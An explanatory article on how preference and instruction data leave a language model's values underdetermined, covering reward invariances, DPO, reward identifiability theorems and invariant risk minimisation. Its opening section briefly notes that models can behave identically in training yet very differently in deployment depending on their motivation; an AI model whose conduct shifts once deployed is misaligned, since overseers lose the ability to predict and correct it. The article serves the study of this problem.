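# Which invariances preference and instruction data determine in a model's values

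## What it means for training data to determine a value

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing and then shape its conduct with much smaller datasets, mainly instruction data and preference data. Instruction data are prompts paired with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. Developers use both to teach skills and to instil values such as honesty or care for the person asking.

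The same training examples usually fit many different sets of values, so something besides the examples determines which set the model acquires. How much the data determine, and what determines the rest, matters in practice because a model in use encounters cases that no example covered.

A model's "values" here are its stable tendencies to favour some things over others across many situations with different options. This definition does not assume that the model has inner experience. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar functional view of motivation, relying only on what models do. Describing a model's values, and not just its individual answers, helps predict its behaviour in new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that two models can behave identically in training and very differently in deployment,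 depending on what motivated the behaviour.

### How developers make and use the data

Training on instruction data is called supervised fine-tuning. The model reads a prompt and its example answer, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make each next word of the example more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes how people once produced most of the data by hand. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yields many pairs of a better and a worse answer. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73 percent of the time.

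Other models can now do much of this writing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists about 2.27 million example answers for one of them, most of them written by other language models. That model's 200,000 preference pairs needed no human judgment. For each prompt, the developers took the preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, reasoning that the larger model is better overall. The label therefore records which model wrote the answer, and any feature on which the two models regularly differ predicts the label as well as quality does.

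There are two common ways to train on preference data. The older one begins with a reward model, a language model refitted to give each answer a single number, its score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores 5 and B scores 3, the difference is 2, and the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible.

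Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for answers like those the reward model learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the best solution to this penalised problem as

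π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model stays in the formula as a factor. Suppose it gives answer B ten times as often as answer A, that A scores 2 points higher, and that β is 1. The reward multiplies the odds of A by e², about 7.4, so the trained model still gives the worse answer B slightly more often.

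Direct preference optimization (DPO), the newer method, does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which is β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, so developers can put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train on the labels directly. The Olmo 3 developers applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order.

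### Underdetermination and scarcity

Suppose developers had unlimited data of some kind. The data determine a property of the model's values if that property is the same in every candidate set of values that fits the data. If the property differs between candidates that fit equally well, it is underdetermined.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) formalises this idea. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the developers need from it, such as the behaviour that earns the most reward. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). This condition is weaker than identifying the one true reward function, because several reward functions may fit the data as long as they all give the same g(R).

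Underdetermination is a separate problem from having too little data. Labellers disagree and make mistakes, so twenty comparisons may not show whether they favour short answers, while twenty thousand probably will. But more examples of the same kind don't reduce underdetermination, because each new example fits all the remaining candidates just as the old ones did. Narrowing the candidates requires different examples, such as ones from varied settings where an accidental pattern no longer holds, or some influence from outside the data.

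Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, make a related distinction between training data that cover too narrow a range of contexts and data that do not determine the model's motivation even in familiar cases. Testing on new examples from the same source does not reveal the second problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented this in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields, where one training procedure could produce many predictors that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in deployment.

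### Two senses of invariance

A reward invariance is a change to a reward function that leaves the data it would produce unchanged. The simplest one follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 105 and 103 give the first answer the same 88 percent chance of being preferred as scores of 5 and 3 do. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also doesn't change the best policy (a policy is a model's whole way of answering), so this ambiguity is harmless for reinforcement learning.

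A reward model's arbitrary offset can still cause trouble when several models are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines reward models by taking, for example, the median of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own offset. The paper therefore adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero. Mathematicians have worked out the exact classes of equivalent rewards for comparisons and for other kinds of data, and these classes can be much larger than the set of rewards that differ only by a fixed offset.

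A feature invariance, by contrast, is something developers want the model to have. A model's judgment is invariant to length if it stays the same when an answer grows longer and nothing else changes. Developers might also want the judgment to be invariant to flattery, or to the nationality of the person asking.

Training data determine that a value is invariant to a feature if every reward function that fits the data is invariant to that feature. They leave this open if some reward invariance, meaning a change to the reward function that preserves every label, can make the reward depend on the feature.

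### A support assistant

An online shop might train a support assistant on preference data in which every preferred answer is accurate and polite and every rejected answer is wrong and rude. If the reward model gives an answer *a* points for accuracy and *p* points for politeness, the preferred answer leads by *a* + *p* on every training pair. If training has brought this lead to 2, at least three values fit every label equally well: caring only about accuracy (*a* = 2, *p* = 0), only about politeness (*a* = 0, *p* = 2), or about both equally (*a* = *p* = 1).

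Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after a purchase, and the shop's limit is 30 days. One draft says curtly that the limit has passed. The other is charming and promises the refund. The curt draft scores *a* − *p* more than the charming one, and the three values give different comparisons of the drafts.

| What the reward model values | *a* | *p* | Chance it gives the preferred answer in a training pair | Chance it gives the curt, correct draft |
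|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Politeness | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |

A million more pairs like the existing ones would help determine *a* + *p* but not *a* − *p*. Moving a point of weight from accuracy to politeness is a reward invariance of this data set, but it breaks the feature invariance the shop presumably wanted, that tone should not affect a judgment about facts. If labelled, the refund case would be a distinguishing example, because the candidate values call for different choices. Enough labelled cases like it would determine *a* − *p*, and the sum and difference together give both weights.

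Instruction data can leave the same gap. If every example answer is accurate and polite, an assistant trained to imitate them should be both whenever possible, but the examples don't show whether to give up accuracy or politeness when the two conflict.

### What decides where the data do not

Three things together determine the result of training: the data, the learner's inductive bias (its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well), and what earlier training left in the model. The shop's reward model is simple enough to show the effect of each.

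Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the fit. Here the fit depends only on *a* + *p*, so each adjustment raises *a* and *p* by the same amount and their difference never changes. However many pairs the model trains on, the curt draft stays at 50 percent if both weights start at zero, and at 12 percent if earlier training left *p* two points ahead of *a*.

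Inductive bias affects the result because the learner picks up some features more readily than others. Politeness shows in a few stock phrases, while judging accuracy requires knowledge of the shop's rules, so suppose politeness registers twice as strongly inside the network. Gradient descent then moves the politeness weight twice as fast, and each unit of that weight counts double, so politeness gains four points for every point that accuracy gains. If both weights start at zero, then when the lead on training pairs reaches 2, politeness supplies 1.6 of it and accuracy 0.4, and the curt draft's chance is 23 percent. Further training on the same kind of data makes the assistant worse on the case that matters, because that chance falls to 8 percent when the lead reaches 4.

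The sums are only an illustration, since a real network has billions of weights and no single one stands for politeness, but the general point holds more widely. Skalse and colleagues note that when a model is deployed in situations very different from those in training, the reward it has learned depends mostly on inductive bias.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on choices built much like the shop's. In one set of examples, a user always chose an option that combined avoiding harm with formal language over one that combined justice with informal language. The test then swapped the styles and asked the models which option the user would pick. Across nine models, predictions matched the moral value only 30 percent of the time and the surface feature otherwise. Every model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and an explicit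 instruction to follow the deeper value raised the rate, but not to 50 percent. Both readings fit the examples, so the surface reading is not a logical error, though it is rarely what a user would want. The examples were in the prompt and no weights changed, so the result measures a leaning in models that were already trained and cannot separate inductive bias from the effects of earlier training.

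Experiments with reward models better isolate the effect of earlier training. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a small language model that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest of three sizes, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more closely.

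A different developer's pretraining might have a larger effect than a different random seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. They then used the reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The two pretrained models' word probabilities already showed the same difference.

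More preference data narrowed the gap, but it took about 100,000 pairs to offset most of it, so part of the difference came from a shortage of data. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team's training method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, which may explain why the difference lasted. It is hard to say how much of the remaining difference is true underdetermination, because the definition concerns unlimited data and every experiment uses a finite amount.

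Developers can also deliberately use earlier training to influence which values a model learns from later data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same statements about cheese. One copy came to favour affordable things in general, and the other came to favour American things.

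## Reward functions that comparisons cannot tell apart

The shop's reward model had one hidden trade-off, between accuracy and politeness. Skalse and colleagues worked out, for reward functions in general, which changes would not show up in several common kinds of training data. In their notation, f(R) is the data that a reward function R would produce in unlimited amounts, and g(R) is what the developers need from R.

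The function f sorts all possible reward functions into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). Skalse and colleagues call this grouping the invariance partition of f. Even unlimited data can only identify the group that contains the true reward, not the true reward itself. The function g also groups reward functions, putting together those that lead to the same result, such as the same best policy. The ambiguity in the data does not affect the application if every group of f lies inside a single group of g.

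No computation on the data can remove their ambiguity. For example, if a dataset records only the order of three answers, no algorithm can recover from it how much better one answer is than another.

### Rewards earned over several steps

The theory covers agents that act in steps. At each step, the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a whole run from a starting state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with each successive reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

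Potential shaping is a way to move reward between steps. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with zero for states that end the task, and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a support assistant looks up an order and then answers the customer, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let the potential be 10 after the lookup, and 0 before the lookup and at the end. The reward for the lookup rises by 9, and the reward for the answer falls by 10. Because the answer comes one step later, its loss is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the return stays the same. Taken literally, the new reward function rewards looking up orders for its own sake, but the same behaviour is optimal under both functions.

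The same cancellation happens on longer trajectories. Shaping lowers the return by exactly the potential of the starting state, so it never changes which action is best.

Another undetected change shifts reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose the assistant offers a replacement for a faulty item, and half of customers accept. The reward might be 4 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal, or the other way round. The average is 2 in both cases, and a rational agent's choices depend only on the average. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states.

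They prove the following results for a fixed environment. In the table, E averages over the next state S′. A transition is impossible if the environment never makes it, and unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state includes it.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that includes every best action | All changes that keep the same actions best in every state | For some function Ψ, E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is best under R₁ |
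| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s)] |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and any change to unreachable transitions | R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on reachable transitions, with Φ = k at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only changes to impossible transitions | R₂ = R₁ on possible transitions |
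| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least a change of scale, and in some environments any change that preserves zero and the order of rewards | R₂ = c · R₁ with c > 0, at least |

A noisily rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the expected return of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with returns in place of scores. Comparisons of fragments are so informative because they include comparisons between a single step and doing nothing. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterize what noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories leave undetermined. It includes everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave undetermined, as well as the reward function's scale.

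Instruction data are examples of behaviour, so the first two rows match them most closely. Optimal behaviour leaves the reward function most ambiguous, since it doesn't show how bad the rejected actions were. It is still enough to reproduce optimal behaviour in the same environment, as is every other source in the table except noiseless comparisons.

### One free constant for every prompt

In chat data the prompt is the starting state, and labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. The labels therefore don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt x to the reward r(x, y) for answer y leaves the predicted labels unchanged. For example, if three answers to a prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 0.73 chance of beating the second and a 0.88 chance of beating the third. Rewards of 12, 11 and 10 give the same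 chances.

DPO makes use of this freedom. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a function of the prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards has a member in which the prompt-only term of the DPO formula is zero, leaving β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). A language model's own probabilities can therefore represent any reward function that fits the comparisons, up to the free constants. DPO sets each constant by choosing the member for which

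Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) = 1,

which is simply the requirement that the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 1, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 become 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. The rewards 12, 11 and 10 become the same three numbers. Both describe a model that gives the answers with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

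The free constant does not affect the choice between answers to one prompt. It matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to find the prompts that a model handles worst. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole subjects, noting that learned scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, states more generally that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons determine only those directions in the weights that affect reward differences. They leave the weight on a prompt's topic undetermined, because both answers share the topic. The shop's data likewise left the balance between accuracy and politeness undetermined.

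The equivalence between DPO and reward modelling also assumes a language model that can give its answers any probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines a less flexible model, with three answers and one adjustable number. Raising the implied reward of the first answer by α lowers that of the second by α and leaves the third unchanged. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and most labels compare the first answer with the third, DPO settles near α = 1. The implied rewards are then about 1, −1 and 0, so the second answer, which is the best, ranks last. A different mix of pairs could give another ranking from the same true rewards, so the values such a model learns depend partly on how often the dataset compares each pair.

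### Why noisy labels can say more than perfect ones

Noiseless comparisons determine only the order of rewards, which is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. For example, three answers have the same order whether their rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0 or 5, 1.5 and 0. But an even gamble between the first and third answers has an expected reward of 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The middle answer, with a reward of 1.5, is therefore better than the gamble only in the first case.

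Labels with Bradley-Terry noise can distinguish a reward of 2 for the first answer from a reward of 5. The first answer beats the middle one 62 percent of the time if its reward is 2, and 97 percent of the time if its reward is 5. Mistakes are more common when two rewards are closer, so the rate of mistakes measures the distance between the rewards.

A language model's choice is a gamble of this kind whenever the model cannot distinguish between the situations it might be in. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats post-training as learning which existing strategy to use for each query. In one of its examples, a model cannot distinguish three queries and must use one strategy for all of them. The strategy with the highest total utility is not the best on any single query. Standard preference training picks a different one, because it adds up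 ranks and ignores how much better one strategy is than another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some utility function for which even unlimited noiseless preferences lead to a result that falls short of the best by some factor. This factor grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. A similar limit holds for a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores in place of the usual exponential ones, so noise helps only if it has the right form.

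The same gap appears when training has to trade one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and a rival that slightly improves the wording on two others, worth 0.2 each. A count of wins favours the rival two to one. They prove that no algorithm with access only to such wins can always select the preferred model. This is because a noiseless order leaves each prompt's scale undetermined, as well as its constant. The constant doesn't affect which model is better, since it adds the same amount to both models' totals.

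These trade-offs occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27 percent ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell.

Choice frequencies could in principle supply the missing scale, but only if the noise model is right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference near 100 percent implies a large difference in reward. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people will almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with it. They will also almost always prefer correct health information to dangerous advice. Both preferences are near 100 percent, though the second difference matters far more. If labellers take more care over some prompts, they make fewer mistakes there, and the fitted reward differences are larger even if the differences in quality are not. Annotators who want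 different things also produce split votes that look like noise.

Frequencies are also hard to observe. Most preference datasets contain only one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note, so a reward model has to pool similar pairs to estimate a rate. It depends on the network which pairs count as similar.

To test an alternative to recording only choices, researchers asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly, with thinner tails, than the Bradley-Terry formula implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less error than a model trained on choices. The payments were hypothetical, and some advantage was to be expected because the first model was trained on the same quantity it was tested on. But the gap should have been small if choices already contained the strength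 of preference in the form that Bradley-Terry assumes.

Labels written by language models may have even less of the useful noise. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats such labels as noiseless, on the grounds that the Bradley-Terry assumptions describe people. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, the larger model's answer always wins. Labels that never conflict give a Bradley-Terry model no finite best fit, because widening every gap between scores makes the labels more probable. *ResponseRank* gives the classical condition for a finite best fit on a fixed set of items, which is that the comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Perfectly consistent labels never meet this condition. The size of the gaps then depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty on large scores.

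### Judging results or judging decisions

A model of human choice needs both the noise formula and an assumption about what quantity people compare. Most work on agents assumes that a labeller who watches two short clips of behaviour prefers the one with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. In one of its illustrations, a car speeds towards a wall but the clip ends before it crashes, while in another clip a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, but the second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

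What unlimited labels determine depends on how people are assumed to judge clips. If people judge by regret, their labels determine the full set of optimal policies, even without noise, because a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and zero-regret clips rank first. If they judge by summed reward, there are several situations in which the labels can fail to determine the optimal policies.

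Even without label noise, two reward functions can rank outcomes identically but favour different actions. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both cases, a labeller who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last.

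When tasks vary in length, comparisons between clips of equal length can fail to determine the best policy, even with noisy labels. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change any of these comparisons, because both clips' totals rise by the same amount. But the agent now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal.

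Preference labels for language models also leave the discount factor undetermined under the summed-reward model, because developers usually treat an entire answer as one step. In a long conversation, the labels therefore do not settle how much a good answer now should count against a better outcome several turns later. For a single question and answer, the dispute between the two models largely disappears. Knox and colleagues show that the models coincide when both clips start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the task.

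Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned a delivery game on a grid, including its rewards, and then compared clips of a van's movements. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. With plenty of data, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often with small datasets. The experiment is good evidence that people judge clips by more than the rewards inside them, but weak evidence about chat, where no one teaches the labellers a reward function first.

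A learner that assumes the wrong model of the labeller can draw false conclusions from consistent labels. In the gamble with a win of 11, a labeller who judges by regret rates the winning and losing clips equally, since both contain the right decision. A learner that assumes the labeller compares summed reward would infer that losing gives as much reward as winning.

### When the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

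Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same weakness. It needs a model of how an agent's actions follow from its rewards, and no simple model describes people accurately. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong this model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

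A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption. With the noisily rational model, the learner can be wrong about the person's behaviour and still find the right optimal policies, provided the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β, the parameter that sets how often people make mistakes, because an error in β just rescales the inferred reward.

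These conditions are hard to meet because people depart systematically from the standard models. Skalse and Abate mention that people often avoid risk and discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, whereas the standard models assume a constant rate. Such a person may regularly fail to choose the best action, which violates even the weaker condition.

Learning the model of behaviour from the same data does not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner will always have degenerate solutions available if it infers the rewards and the decision process together and favours the simplest combination. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them. Partial improvements therefore seem worth making, even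 though the theorems offer no guarantee for a model that is only nearly right.

### From one environment to another

The table covers only a fixed environment. An ambiguity that is harmless there can become serious when the environment changes, as the replacement offer shows. While half of customers accept, rewards of 4 for acceptance and 0 for refusal give the same average, 2, as rewards of 0 and 4. If 90 percent accept in a new market, the averages become 3.6 and 0.4. Other pairs that average 2 in the original market can give any average in the new one. For example, rewards of 124.5 and −120.5 give an average of 100.

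Skalse and colleagues prove in general that data from a source that cannot detect S′-redistribution do not constrain the learned reward for actions whose results have different probabilities in a new environment. For any target values for those actions, some reward function fits all the training data and gives each action its target value. The theorem applies to optimal and noisily rational behaviour. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of trajectories that show what happened after each action, because those comparisons depend on the reward for each outcome separately. But a chat labeller usually sees an answer and not its consequences, so the learned reward could be unconstrained in the same way for assistants that act in the world.

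The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be redistributed across next states, and the offer earns 2 whatever the customer does. That restriction removes the ambiguity, but the reward can still be wrong. If the shop cares about acceptances, a fixed reward of 2 is wrong in a market where the true average is 3.6.

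Skalse and Abate extend the result to very small changes and to the discount factor. Suppose the training data come from an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, and the learned reward will guide an agent with 0.98. Potential shaping that is undetectable at 0.99 leaves a remainder of 0.01 · Φ(s′) at 0.98, which acts as a bonus for entering states with high potential. A potential of 1,000 produces a bonus of 10. Since the data do not limit the potential, the bonus can outweigh the true reward. For the same reason, a learner that is slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about how the environment works, is not guaranteed to learn a nearly correct reward. On Skalse and Abate's scale, where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the learned and true rewards.

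These are worst cases, and a small change does much damage only if the rewards are extreme. If the share of customers who accept rose only from 50 to 51 percent, making the offer worth 100 would take rewards of 4,902 and −4,898. A learner biased towards small or simple rewards would be unlikely to arrive at them, but that protection comes entirely from the learner's bias, not from the training data.

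Data from several environments can narrow down the reward function more than data from one. Suppose the data fix the average reward of the offer at 2 where half of customers accept, and at 3.6 where 90 percent do. Only a reward of 4 for acceptance and 0 for refusal fits both averages. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied have similar ambiguities within one environment, and they suggest collecting data from more than one.

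## Coloured digits and learning from varied settings

Collecting data from several environments can narrow down both which features a model relies on and which rewards fit its data. An environment is a portion of the training data with its own statistics, such as the examples from one country or one year. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but isn't something the developers intend the model to use. If the feature predicts the label better in some environments than in others, a learner that compares environments can detect and drop it, even if nobody named it in advance.

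In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called IRM. Their opening example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. It therefore misclassifies a cow on a beach. To test their method, they built a simpler problem in which they controlled every correlation.

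### The coloured-digit experiment

The problem uses MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 (label 0) from the digits 5 to 9 (label 1). Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image by its digit, flipped a random 25 percent of the labels, and then coloured each image red or green. Red went with label 1 and green with label 0 for 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. In the test environment this held for only 10 percent, so predicting the label from colour usually gave the wrong answer.

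A rule that uses only shape is therefore right 75 percent of the time in every setting, while a rule that uses only colour is right 85 percent of the time in training and 10 percent in the test. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over all the pooled data, so it favours colour. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, with two theoretical values for comparison.

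| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. Its test accuracy was about six points below that of a network trained on images without colour.

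The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the original experimenters chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points this out and repeats the experiment with random settings and a different loss. IRM still clearly outperformed ordinary training. But choosing among the IRM runs by their performance in the training environments alone would have selected a network that did notably worse in the test environment than one that always outputs zero, which favours neither label.

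### Why a comparison rules out colour

The table compares the two features by giving the probability that the label is 1, given what the learner sees, if both labels are equally common.

| What the learner sees | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit from 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Red | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A digit from 5 to 9, in red | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
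| A digit from 5 to 9, in green | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The combined rows follow from Bayes' rule. In the first environment, for example, the probability for a red digit from 5 to 9 is (0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), or 0.92. Only the row for shape alone is the same in both training environments. A learner that requires a constant relationship between its features and the label must therefore discard colour, whether alone or combined with shape.

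Arjovsky and colleagues state the requirement for any representation Φ, meaning any way of turning an input X into features. Φ is invariant if

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment,

for every feature value h that the environments share, where Y is the label.

Giving extra weight to the harder environment would not have the same effect, because even there colour is right 80 percent of the time, which is more often than shape. Colour should be rejected because its reliability changes between environments, and no average or worst case over the training environments measures that change.

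If colour matched the label 85 percent of the time in both training environments, the row for red would read 0.85 and 0.85, and every other row would be constant too. Shape, colour and their combination would all pass the test, and the most accurate rule would follow colour. The data would not determine whether the model relied on colour, however many images they contained.

Splitting one dataset at random produces useless environments, because both halves have the same statistics. Shuffling data from different sources also destroys the information needed to compare them. Arjovsky and colleagues mention that the makers of MNIST did this when they mixed images from different groups of writers.

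Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooling the environments loses information that no method can recover from the pooled data alone. In their example, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75 percent of cases, only shape matches in 11.25 percent, only colour in 21.25 percent, and neither in 3.75 percent. Arjovsky's two environments produce these figures when pooled. Another pair produces the same figures, with colour right 85 percent of the time in both environments and shape right 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. In this second pair, colour is the invariant feature and shape is spurious, but no method can tell from the pooled examples alone which pair they came from.

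They then built both versions and reversed the spurious feature in each test environment. One of the methods they compared, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), infers the environments from the errors of a first, biased model.

| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
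| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference did well in the first version because it assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature, which was true in that case. The learner's inductive bias determined which feature it treated as invariant unless environment labels were provided, in which case the data determined it.

### The training objective

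IRM divides a model into a representation Φ and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R^e(w ∘ Φ) be the model's average loss in environment e. The exact objective is

minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w has the lowest loss of any classifier on top of Φ, in every training environment e.

The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best choice in every environment. For common losses, the best classifier outputs the conditional expectation of the label, so the constraint amounts to the invariance condition above. The sum rewards accuracy, which is necessary because a representation that discarded all of its input could also satisfy the constraint.

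This problem is hard to solve, because checking any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for it in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient ∇ measures how the loss in environment e would change if all predictions were scaled by the same factor. It is zero when no such scaling would reduce the loss. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

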